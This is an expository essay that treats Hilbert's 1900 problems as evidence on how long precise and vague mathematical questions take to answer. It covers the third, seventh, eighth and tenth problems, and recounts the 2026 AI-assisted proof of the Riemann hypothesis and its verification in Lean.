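# Hilbert's 1900 problems as evidence on how long precise and vague questions take to answer

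## Hilbert's list and what counts as a precise or a vague problem

Hilbert's problems are 23 questions and research tasks in mathematics published in 1900 by David Hilbert, a German who was already one of the most respected mathematicians of his generation. They cover the foundations of mathematics, number theory, algebra, geometry and analysis (the branch that grew out of calculus), and mathematicians have often measured their progress by them since. Some are questions with a definite answer, such as whether numbers of a certain kind are always irrational. Others are general tasks. The sixth is to find axioms for physics, and the last is to develop one branch of mathematics further.

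That mixture makes the list useful as evidence for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Many of alignment's questions have not yet been stated exactly, beginning with what it would mean for a system to pursue what someone intends. People who work on AI or make decisions about it would like to know how long such questions take to answer. No theory supplies a figure, so they have to look at how long earlier questions took. Hilbert's list suits this purpose because one person wrote down exact and inexact questions at the same time, and mathematicians have tracked them for the 126 years since. The sample is small, and it is biased because Hilbert picked problems that he expected later generations to solve, and the prestige of solving one drew talent that most open questions never attract. Waiting times on the list may therefore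 be shorter than for questions in general.

### The Paris address

In the winter of 1899–1900 Hilbert was invited to give one of the main addresses at the second International Congress of Mathematicians, in Paris in August 1900. According to Thiele's *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, he hesitated between replying to a lecture that Henri Poincaré had given at the previous congress and presenting a collection of open questions. His friend Hermann Minkowski favoured the questions, and predicted in a letter of 5 January 1900 that people would still be talking about such a lecture decades later. Hilbert kept wavering, and he did not have page proofs until mid-July, at the end of a term in which he was also lecturing ten hours a week. By then he had missed the congress deadline, and the programme went out without his name.

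Hilbert gave his lecture on the morning of 8 August at the Sorbonne, in a joint side session on history and teaching. According to the congress record in MacTutor's *1900 ICM*, the organisers later printed it among the plenary lectures because of its importance. Hilbert had cut the talk to ten problems on the advice of his friends, and historians do not fully agree on which ten. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, includes the twelfth and leaves out the seventh. Charlotte Angas Scott (1900), who reported on the meeting for American readers in *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris*, describes a question that belongs to the seventh. Scott's account deserves more weight because she wrote it at the time.

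In the discussion afterwards, which Scott called "rather desultory", the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano objected that his compatriots had already produced the kind of axioms for arithmetic that Hilbert asked for in his second problem. Hilbert's printed text emphasizes a proof that the axioms can never lead to a contradiction, and he did not alter it to take account of the Italian work. So an expert thought the problem was largely solved within minutes of hearing it, while Hilbert considered it open. Such disagreement is a good practical sign that a problem is less exact than it looks.

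All 23 problems appeared that autumn in the journal of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, and again in 1901, with three additions, in a second German journal. Mary Winston Newson's English translation of the 1901 version appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in July 1902. Hilbert nearly included a twenty-fourth problem, which Thiele found in one of Hilbert's notebooks. The problem was to find criteria for judging one proof of a theorem simpler than another, and to develop a general theory of methods of proof. Hilbert did not record why he dropped it.

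### Hilbert's tests of a good problem

In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) described what he looked for in a problem before presenting his list. It should be clear enough to explain to "the first man whom you meet on the street", a standard he took from an old French mathematician. It should also be hard enough to tempt people, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". He cautioned that it is difficult, and often impossible, to judge a problem's value in advance, because that value depends on what the science gains from it.

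A question can be clear in this sense, meaning easy to grasp, and still depend on a word that nobody has defined. Hilbert asks for exactness elsewhere in his address, where he describes what a solution must look like. One must be able to prove it correct in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses, which the statement of the problem must imply and which "must always be exactly formulated". Several of the problems on his own list do not meet this standard of exactness.

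His requirement rests on the notions of axiom and proof. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt without deriving it from anything else, such as the assumption in Euclid's geometry that exactly one parallel to a given line runs through any point beside it. To axiomatize a subject is to choose a short list of such statements from which the rest follows. A proof is a finite chain of logical steps from the axioms to the statement in question. Working mathematicians skip most of the steps, and Hilbert remarked that even in arithmetic they do not habitually trace their reasoning back to the axioms. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in an artificial language such as Lean, and a computer program checks each one. The program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the conclusion as written expresses the question people had in mind. If nobody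 has managed to state the question precisely, the author cannot write a conclusion for the program to check.

Hilbert's best-known remark is that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*" (Latin for "we shall not know"). He meant that "every definite mathematical problem" must be open to an exact settlement, either by an answer or by a proof that no solution is possible. He presented this as a conviction that all mathematicians shared and none had proved. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. The Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) describes this as a fatal blow to Hilbert's hope of complete knowledge. Even before Gödel, though, Hilbert's conviction covered only definite problems, and the questions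 of most interest for the comparison with alignment are those that are not yet definite.

### Precise, partly precise and vague

A *precise* problem is one worded exactly enough that experts would agree whether a proposed answer settles it. In the seventeenth, for example, Hilbert asked whether every polynomial in several variables that never has a negative value can be written as a quotient of sums of squares of polynomials. Every term in the question had an agreed meaning in 1900.

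A *partly precise* problem looks exact but either uses a term that nobody has yet defined or allows two or more readings. In the tenth problem, Hilbert asked for "a process" that decides, in a finite number of operations, whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Any mathematician of the time would have recognised such a process on seeing one, but nobody could have proved that none exists, because that requires a definition covering every possible process. MacTutor's *David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems* notes that Hilbert also could not yet rely on the modern axioms of set theory or the general concept of a topological space.

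A *vague* problem is a request or a direction of work with no agreed test of when it is done. The clearest case is the twenty-third, "Further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", the study of curves and surfaces that minimize a quantity such as length or travel time. No theorem could complete that task. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics.

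These grades apply to the wording of 1900. A problem that somebody later made exact can seem in hindsight to have always been exact, and grading it by its later form would hide the delay being studied. The grades also apply to single questions, and one entry on the list may include several. The fifth, on continuous groups of transformations (families of movements such as the rotations of a sphere), contains a specific question about whether a certain smoothness assumption is necessary and a much broader one about functions in general. In 2000, Grattan-Guinness thought the broader question was still far from answered and suspected that specialists had not properly separated the two.

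Whether an entry is a problem or a research programme is a matter of judgement. Thiele counts eight of the 23 as reading more like research programmes. Grattan-Guinness is stricter about some entries and more lenient about others. In his table of how many problems each entry contains, he leaves open whether the second, sixth and fifteenth contain any. Any count of "vague" problems on the list is therefore uncertain by several entries, which is a lot in a sample of 23.

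The vagueness of some entries in Hilbert's list seems deliberate, while haste may explain that of others. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics interviewed by the Simons Foundation, defends the loose entries as "vague for a purpose", because they leave mathematicians room to find the right question. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* likens the list to a term paper thrown together at the last minute, but then asks why a list of unsolved problems ought to be tidy. It compares the list with the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute issued in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize and a careful official statement of what would count as a solution. Hilbert was short of time, and Thiele thinks this probably explains some of the unevenness. But Hilbert seems to have known what he was leaving open in at least the sixth and twenty-third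 problems. He introduced the twenty-third by saying that he had so far kept to problems "as definite and special as possible" and would now close with a general one. By Scott's account, he also told his audience that in arithmetic and physics the formulation of the axioms is sometimes itself the problem.

People often call a question "well-posed" when they mean that it is stated exactly, which is the sense relevant to Hilbert's list. In the theory of differential equations, the word has a narrower meaning, which the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced in 1902. A problem is well-posed in his sense if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well posed problem* notes that practical questions in fields such as seismology often fail these conditions. For example, a seismologist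 may ask exactly what rock structure lies below the surface, but tiny errors in measuring tremors at the surface can lead to very different answers. That question is still precise in the sense used here, even though it is ill-posed in Hadamard's.

### Three dates and four endings

Three dates describe a problem's history: the years in which it was posed, first stated exactly, and answered. The formalization time is the gap between the first two dates, and the answer time is the gap between the last two. The tenth problem was posed in 1900, first stated exactly in 1936 and answered in 1970, so its formalization time is 36 years and its answer time is 34. A precise problem is stated exactly when it is posed, so its formalization time is zero.

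The starting date is 1900 for every entry, although many of the questions are older. Bernhard Riemann, for instance, published the main conjecture in the eighth problem in 1859. Using the same starting date makes the entries comparable but understates how long some of them waited for an answer. The second date is the least certain of the three, because it depends on which exact version of the problem one accepts as faithful to the original. A vague problem may never have a second date, or it may have several, as happened when the sixth was split into separate questions. A problem that is still open has no third date, so only a minimum wait is known.

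A problem can end in a proof of what the question proposed. On Hilbert's list, this sometimes means proving that something cannot be done. In the third problem, for example, Hilbert expected an impossibility and asked for a rigorous proof of it.

A problem can also end in a disproof. If the problem is to prove that something holds in every case, one counterexample is enough. If the problem is to find a method, the disproof must show that no such method exists. Hilbert's own example was the search for a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using roots, which ended when mathematicians proved that there is none. He regarded this as a fully satisfactory solution, "although in another sense than that originally intended".

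Independence is a stranger outcome, in which neither a statement nor its opposite can be derived from a given set of axioms. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's axiom about parallels from his other axioms, until they discovered a geometry in which the other axioms hold and the parallel axiom fails. Since all the axioms hold in ordinary geometry, the others can neither prove nor disprove the parallel axiom. Independence is always relative to a particular list of axioms, so a new axiom can reopen the question, which is why logicians still argue over Hilbert's first problem. Proof, disproof and independence each count as a resolution, but it matters which one occurred.

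The remaining possibility is that people replace the question with a more exact one that they can answer. Hilbert's example was the perpetual motion machine. After inventors had long tried to build one, physicists asked instead what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible, and this led them to the law of the conservation of energy. Answering the new question also settled the old one, because the law explains why the machine cannot work. Sometimes, though, the exact question has a complete answer, but people who cared about the original one argue, with some justification, that the answer doesn't address what they wanted to know.

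## Problems 3, 7 and 8: three precise questions answered after less than a year, 34 years and 126 years

The third, seventh and eighth problems each contain at least one precise question, with a formalization time of zero, but the answer times differ greatly. Max Dehn, a student of Hilbert's, settled the third problem within months of the Paris address. The main question of the seventh was not answered until 1934, and the best-known question of the eighth, the Riemann hypothesis, not until 20 November 2026.

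### Problem 3: cutting one solid into another

Mathematicians showed in the early nineteenth century that any polygon can be cut into finitely many polygonal pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of equal area, such as a triangle into a square. The theory of area therefore needs nothing beyond cutting and matching. Volume seemed to need more. Euclid's proof that two triangular pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have equal volumes divides them into smaller and smaller parts without end, and Carl Friedrich Gauss complained in letters to a friend that nobody had found a way to avoid this.

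In his third problem, Hilbert asked for two tetrahedra (solids with four triangular faces) of equal base and equal height that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after matching extra pieces are attached to both. He suspected that such a pair existed. "Matching" means congruent, or of the same shape and size, and the other terms in the request were just as familiar.

To prove that no cutting works, one has to rule out infinitely many ways of cutting. Dehn did it by finding a quantity that stays the same however one cuts a solid and rearranges the pieces. Volume is one such quantity, but it is no help when the volumes are equal. The quantity that now bears his name, the Dehn invariant, depends on the edges. At each edge of a solid two faces meet at an angle, the dihedral angle, which for a cube is 90 degrees, or π/2. Pair the length ℓ of each edge with its dihedral angle θ, write the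 pair as ℓ⊗θ, and add up the pairs for all the edges:

D = ℓ₁⊗θ₁ + ℓ₂⊗θ₂ + ℓ₃⊗θ₃ + …

Pairs with the same angle combine by adding their lengths, and pairs with the same length combine by adding their angles. Any pair whose angle is a rational multiple of π counts as zero. (This is the modern form of the definition, which the Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger developed around 1950. Dehn's own version was clumsier.)

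These rules match what happens when a solid is cut. A cut across an edge leaves two shorter edges with the old angle, and their lengths add up to the old length. A cut along an edge splits its angle into two angles that add up to the old one. A cut can also create new edges. The angles of the pieces that meet at a new edge add up to π if the edge runs across a face and to 2π if it lies inside the solid. The definition discards both amounts. It must also discard every rational multiple of π, because one can divide an edge into n equal parts and rewrite ℓ⊗θ as (ℓ/n)⊗nθ. So the Dehn invariants of the pieces add up to that of the whole, and two solids that can be cut into matching pieces must have the same Dehn invariant.

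A cube has twelve edges, all with the angle π/2, so its Dehn invariant is zero. A regular tetrahedron with edges of length ℓ has six, each with the angle θ = arccos(1/3), or about 70.5 degrees, so its invariant is 6ℓ⊗θ. This is zero only if θ is a rational multiple of π. The formula cos((n+1)θ) = 2 cos θ cos(nθ) − cos((n−1)θ) implies that cos(nθ) is always a fraction aₙ/3ⁿ, where a₀ = a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − 9aₙ₋₁. The numerators run 1, 1, −7, −23, 17 and so on. None is divisible by 3, because doubling a number that is not divisible by 3 and subtracting a multiple of 9 gives another number that is not divisible by 3. If θ were a rational multiple of π, nθ would be a whole number of full turns for some positive n. Then cos(nθ) would be 1, and aₙ would equal 3ⁿ, which is divisible by 3. So the tetrahedron's invariant is not zero, and nobody can cut the tetrahedron into pieces that form a cube.

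Hilbert had asked for two tetrahedra of equal base and height, and they can be found with the same invariant. Place one with corners at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another with corners at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Both stand on a right triangle of area 1/2 and have height 1. The second has dihedral angles of 90, 60 and 45 degrees, so its Dehn invariant is zero. The first has three edges of length √2 where the angle is half of π − arccos(1/3), which is not a rational multiple of π either, so its invariant is not zero. Attaching congruent solids to both tetrahedra changes the two invariants by the same amount, so the extra pieces that Hilbert allowed make no difference. Dehn published the result on cutting in 1900 and dealt with the extra pieces in a second paper soon afterwards. Newson's 1902 translation of the list included a footnote reporting that the third problem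 had been solved.

The French mathematician Raoul Bricard nearly solved Problem 3 in 1896. He published a condition on dihedral angles that any two solids must satisfy if they can be cut into matching pieces, and the cube and the regular tetrahedron fail it. The condition is correct, but his proof had a gap. Because the question was exact, other mathematicians could identify the step that failed, and Hilbert could treat the problem as open without any argument over what Bricard had meant.

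Ludwik Birkenmajer had already found a proof in 1884, which neither Hilbert nor Dehn knew about. *Equidecomposability of Polyhedra* (Ciesielska and Ciesielski, 2018) describes how Władysław Kretkowski set much the same question for an 1882 prize competition of the Academy of Arts and Sciences in Kraków. Contestants had to cut one tetrahedron into pieces that form another of equal volume, or prove that this was impossible. Birkenmajer proved it impossible by a method different from Dehn's, but he never published the proof, and it lay in the archives for more than a century. Counted from the competition, the question still took only two years to answer. But dates of this kind record when an answer became known to the profession, and somebody may have had it earlier.

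The natural next question was whether two solids with the same volume and the same Dehn invariant can always be cut into matching pieces. The Swiss mathematician Jean-Pierre Sydler proved in 1965 that they can. This question was as precise as Hilbert's and concerned the same objects, but it took about 65 years to answer.

### Problem 7: powers of algebraic numbers

A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0, and transcendental if it solves none. Proving that a particular number is transcendental is usually hard. Charles Hermite proved it for e, the base of natural logarithms, in 1873, and Ferdinand Lindemann for π in 1882. Hilbert asked whether α^β is always transcendental, or at least irrational, when α is an algebraic number other than 0 or 1 and β is algebraic and irrational. His examples were 2^√2, which is about 2.665,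 and e^π, which is a power of this type because it is one of the values of (−1)^(−i).

In 1929 Alexander Gelfond proved that α^β is transcendental when β is the square root of a negative whole number or a similar imaginary number, which covers e^π. In 1930 Rodion Kuzmin extended the method to exponents that are real square roots, which covers 2^√2. In 1934 Gelfond and, independently, Theodor Schneider proved the full result that if α is algebraic and not 0 or 1, and β is algebraic and irrational, then every value of α^β is transcendental. This result, the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, is the stronger of the two conclusions Hilbert had offered.

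Schneider's version of the proof is a little easier to describe. It assumes the opposite, that γ = α^β is algebraic, and considers the points z = a + bβ, where a and b are whole numbers. At these points, z and α^z = α^a γ^b are both algebraic. If F(z) is any polynomial in z and α^z with whole-number coefficients, its values there are therefore algebraic too.

The next step is to choose the coefficients of F so that it vanishes at many of the points. Each zero puts conditions on the coefficients. If there are sufficiently more coefficients than conditions, a counting argument shows that the conditions have a solution in whole numbers that are not all zero and not too large. By complex analysis, a function that has many zeros in a region and does not grow too fast outside it must be extremely small at other points nearby. But a non-zero algebraic number of limited complexity cannot be arbitrarily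 close to zero, just as a non-zero fraction with denominator 100 cannot be closer to zero than 1/100. With the right choice of sizes, the values of F at the next batch of points are smaller than this minimum size, so they must be zero.

Repeating the argument gives more zeros each time, until F vanishes at all the points. Since β is irrational, the points are all different, and at least on the order of R² of them lie within a distance R of the origin. A function built like F can have only on the order of R zeros there unless it is zero everywhere, which F cannot be, because no polynomial equation links α^z to z. So assuming that γ is algebraic leads to a contradiction.

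Gelfond's method came partly from an apparently unrelated subject. In 1915 George Pólya studied functions that take whole-number values at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and proved that, apart from polynomials, none grows more slowly than 2^z. Gelfond saw that the same kind of reasoning could be used to prove that numbers are transcendental. Much of what he needed was therefore already in print when Hilbert made a forecast about the seventh problem around 1920.

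### Hilbert's forecast

The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, then a student in Göttingen and later a leading number theorist, and Constance Reid tells it in her biography *Hilbert* (1970). In a lecture on number theory around 1920, Hilbert gave examples of questions that look simple but are extremely hard. He said there had been a good deal of progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and he hoped to live to see it proved. Fermat's last theorem says that no two nth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another nth power when n is greater than 2. Hilbert said it needed new methods, and that the youngest people in the room might see a proof. He said nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental.

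| Question | Hilbert's expectation, about 1920 | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | in his own lifetime | 2026 |
| Fermat's last theorem | perhaps in the lifetime of his youngest listeners | 1995 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | in no listener's lifetime | 1930 |

The true order was the reverse. Hilbert died in 1943, 13 years after the question he had put last was answered and 83 years too early for the one he had put first. Reid adds that Siegel found a proof for 2^√2 soon after Gelfond's first paper and wrote to Hilbert about it, reminding him of the lecture.

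This is one listener's recollection, published half a century later, and the reversal is so neat that the story may have been embellished. But it fits what Hilbert wrote in 1900, when he called the transcendence question very difficult and was certain it would require entirely new methods. The forecast was also reasonable on the evidence he had. In 1914 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy had proved that infinitely many of the numbers the Riemann hypothesis concerns are where Riemann expected them to be. There had been no visible progress on 2^√2. Hilbert seems to have judged how close each problem was to being solved by its recent progress, and that misled him. All three questions were exact, and their wording gave no indication of how long they would take to answer.

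### Problem 8: what the Riemann hypothesis is

The eighth problem has the title "Problems of prime numbers" and contains several questions. The most famous goes back to a paper of 1859 by Bernhard Riemann. He studied the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p, so we can learn about all the primes at once by studying the function. Riemann extended the function to every complex number s except 1 and asked where it equals zero. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are easy to find, and infinitely many others, all with real part between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very probable that these others all have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line, now called the critical line.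 The web collection *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his remark that he had put the search for a proof aside after "some quick unsuccessful attempts".

The integral Li(x) approximates the number of primes up to x, and each zero contributes a wave-like correction of roughly size x^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. The zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically about the critical line, so any zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right with a larger correction. The total error is therefore smallest when all the zeros lie on the line, which is why Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over how far the primes can depart from their expected number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and Li(x) overestimates this count by about 38,000. If the hypothesis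 is true, the error there is at most about 1.1 million.

Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" before anyone proved the hypothesis itself (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof in November 2026 made all of them unconditional.

### The partial results of 2026

For a century after Hardy, mathematicians made progress by proving that at least a certain share of the zeros lies on the critical line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is greater than zero. Norman Levinson raised the proven minimum to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to two fifths in 1989. By 2020 it had reached about 41.6%, some eight percentage points above Levinson's result 46 years earlier.

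In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, reported a jump to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote programs, tested claims on known zeros and checked one another's arguments, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced that relied on the hypothesis being true. Several mathematicians had recently removed the need for that assumption, and Claude combined their published work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce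 negative ones, then used averages over the zeros to bound how many directions of each type there can be.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Two of its mathematicians had examined the work, as had two outside experts, including Conrey. About three months later, one of those two Anthropic mathematicians found the proof by another route, so even people very close to the answer could not reliably predict when it would come.

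The next step narrowed the region where zeros can be. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin had proved in 1896 that no zero has real part exactly 1, and de la Vallée Poussin soon excluded a thin region beside that boundary. That region becomes narrower higher up, and nobody could exclude a strip of constant width. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that a strip of constant width beside the boundary contains no zeros. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results produced by its AI, including a proof of this hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist whose techniques the proof uses, as saying that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. The proof introduced no new concepts but combined known ideas in an unexpected way, and specialists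 had unpacked it within two weeks.

Neither result implies the other. The August result left open the possibility that a third of the zeros lay off the critical line, some of them arbitrarily close to the edge of the critical strip. The October result ruled out zeros near the edge but did not prove that any more zeros lie on the line.

### The proof of 20 November 2026

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that govern how primes spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. They had been working together for months, and the steps that led directly to the proof began in early October.

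The argument descends from one in a simpler setting. Number theorists often study an analogue of the whole numbers built from polynomials, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis was proved in the 1940s. Around 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof. To bound the number of points on a curve, he constructed a function that vanishes many times at each of them. Because the function can have only so many zeros, the number of points is limited too. The proof of the Gelfond–Schneider theorem also gets its contradiction from a function with too many zeros. For whole numbers, nothing obvious corresponds to vanishing many times at a point, because that would amount to differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude obtained a substitute by chaining theta lifts, which convert one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has a length of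 about √X, which Claude suggested.

Alpöge published no paper, but released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The exactness of the old question was useful here, because *Mathlib*, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean, contained a formal statement of it well before the proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports. Alpöge therefore could not have adjusted the wording to fit what he had proved. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and an arbitrary value should not affect whether the statement is true.

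Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any proof checked in Lean. Torres (2026) summarizes them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the theorem as written in Lean express what mathematicians mean by it? Does Lean accept all the files without an error? Is the theorem they establish really the one announced? And does the proof pass only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking?

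Andrew Sutherland of MIT started on these the same day, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run the checks. His log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), records that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without error and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then exported the whole proof as a file of about 62 billion bytes and ran it through checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's own. One accepted it after 28 minutes and another after three and a quarter. Five files exceeded a default time limit in one checker and passed when Sutherland raised it, and older versions of two checkers could not read a construction that the proof uses. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file that evening.

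It had finished by the following afternoon. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of the language and the library certified that the statement and the proof are correct, and declared "full confidence" in the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem is, in effect, character for character the same as Mathlib's own statement. The certification also covers the more remote possibility that Lean's logic is flawed. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

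### A proof without a readable account

The answer was certain within about a day, but almost nobody understood it. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke, since he had let the text grow for fun. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and he says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

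Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof on those terms. The number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He argues that Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that throwing this one away would have made no sense. He compares Alpöge to someone who has taken a book off a library shelf, and everybody can now try to read it, though he later conceded that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit. He ends the post by saying that work on the hypothesis can now begin.

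The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it accepts that a proof has been "found and formally verified" but describes getting from there to a rigorous human understanding as arduous. It has announced no decision on the prize. Its rules require a proof to be generally accepted by mathematicians as well as correct, and it considers the slowness of its procedure an advantage. The proof settles the question by Hilbert's own test, which requires a finite number of steps from exactly formulated hypotheses, but so far it has not explained why the primes behave as they do.

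### The human-written draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a second proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis became public. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo, and stressed that it was entirely human work (Vakil, *Hurried Announcement*, 2026). He wrote that Conrad had been checking the draft for months, that it looked good so far, and that the plan had been to invite Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before anyone announced it.

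The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in poor shape, though not hopeless. According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report by a Chinese news agency, mathematicians who read the draft with the help of AI models reported after about eight hours that one important calculation may be wrong and one inference does not hold. The part that should derive the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, so it neither states nor proves the main theorem. Masullo, who worked on the project for some twelve years, has said that the mathematics is complete but the writing is not, that the draft was unfit to circulate, and that he knew it contained many errors. Conrad said that a major revision was under way. As of late November 2026, there was no complete text to check.

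Persiflage had different doubts. Rumours that Masullo could prove this and several other famous conjectures had circulated since about 2017, and nothing Persiflage had heard made him expect much to come of them. He also gives little weight to the errors that AI readers report, because they often treat easily fixed problems as serious objections, and he admits that he could be wrong about all of this.

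The two releases claim to answer the same exact question. Dozens of strangers checked Alpöge's 17 million lines within a day. An expert in the field spent months on Masullo's 940 pages, and other mathematicians then found serious problems in them within hours. An exact question makes an answer checkable in principle, but how quickly people can check it depends on the form of the answer. Before 2026, slow checking was an obstacle for the Riemann hypothesis. *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* repeats the joke that it is easier to prove the hypothesis than to get somebody to read the proof, and Maier remarks that claimed proofs appear every year and that nearly all are wrong.

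### Goldbach's conjecture and twin primes

Hilbert hoped that fully understanding Riemann's formula would let mathematicians attack two further questions. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is 11 + 17. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Both are as precise as the Riemann hypothesis, and both still appear to be open in December 2026.

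The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis helps with Goldbach's conjecture but does not settle it. In the 1920s Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that, if the hypothesis holds, exceptions to the conjecture must be very rare, with at most about √X among the even numbers up to X. The proof makes that result unconditional, but nobody has found a way to rule out exceptions entirely. Harald Helfgott had already proved a weaker statement in 2013, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes.

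The hypothesis would add almost nothing to work on twin primes, because specialists have had a theorem since 1965 that is just as strong on average. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved, without the hypothesis, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million, and by 2014 a group of collaborators had reduced the number to 246. The bound stayed there for twelve years, until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 without AI in the late summer of 2026. Within days, others used AI to lower it further. A social-media post of 3 September by theHigherGeometer (2026) records a bound of 212, which an AI laboratory obtained by building on Stadlmann's work, and then a bound of 186 from a larger company. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, identifies OpenAI as the company at the centre of the resulting controversy.

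Lowering the bound from 186 to 2 is harder than it looks. All these bounds come from sieve methods, which cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number of them, and which cannot get below 6 even on very optimistic assumptions. A proof will need another idea, and the speed of the recent improvements is a poor guide to when somebody will have it. For both conjectures, Hilbert's list shows only that the wait is at least 126 years.

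## Problem 10: a question that waited 36 years for the definition of one word

Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a process that decides whether a Diophantine equation, meaning a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and any number of unknowns, has an integer solution. Every term in the request had a settled meaning in 1900 except "process". Logicians defined that word in 1936, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such process exists.

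### Why only a negative answer needed a definition

Poonen's 2008 survey *Undecidability in Number Theory* illustrates the difficulty with sums of three cubes. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 has the solution 3, 1, 1. With 30 on the right-hand side, the smallest solution is −283,059,965, −2,218,888,517 and 2,220,422,932, which nobody knew until 1999. The case of 33 was still open when Poonen wrote. In 2019 Andrew Booker found a solution whose three numbers each have 16 digits.

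One way to search for solutions is to try all numbers up to 10, then all numbers up to 100, and so on. If the equation has a solution, the search will eventually find it. If it has none, the search will go on forever without showing that no solution exists. Hilbert wanted a method that would also show when an equation has no solution. Such methods exist for some kinds of equation. For example, any whole-number solution of x³ − 7x + 6 = 0 must divide 6, so there are only eight numbers to test.

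A positive answer needed no definition of "process", because mathematicians would have recognised a method for all equations when they saw one. Proving that no such method exists did require a definition, because the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody in 1900 could say what all processes have in common. Dehn also had to rule out infinitely many possibilities in the third problem, but everyone knew what it meant to cut a solid with flat cuts.

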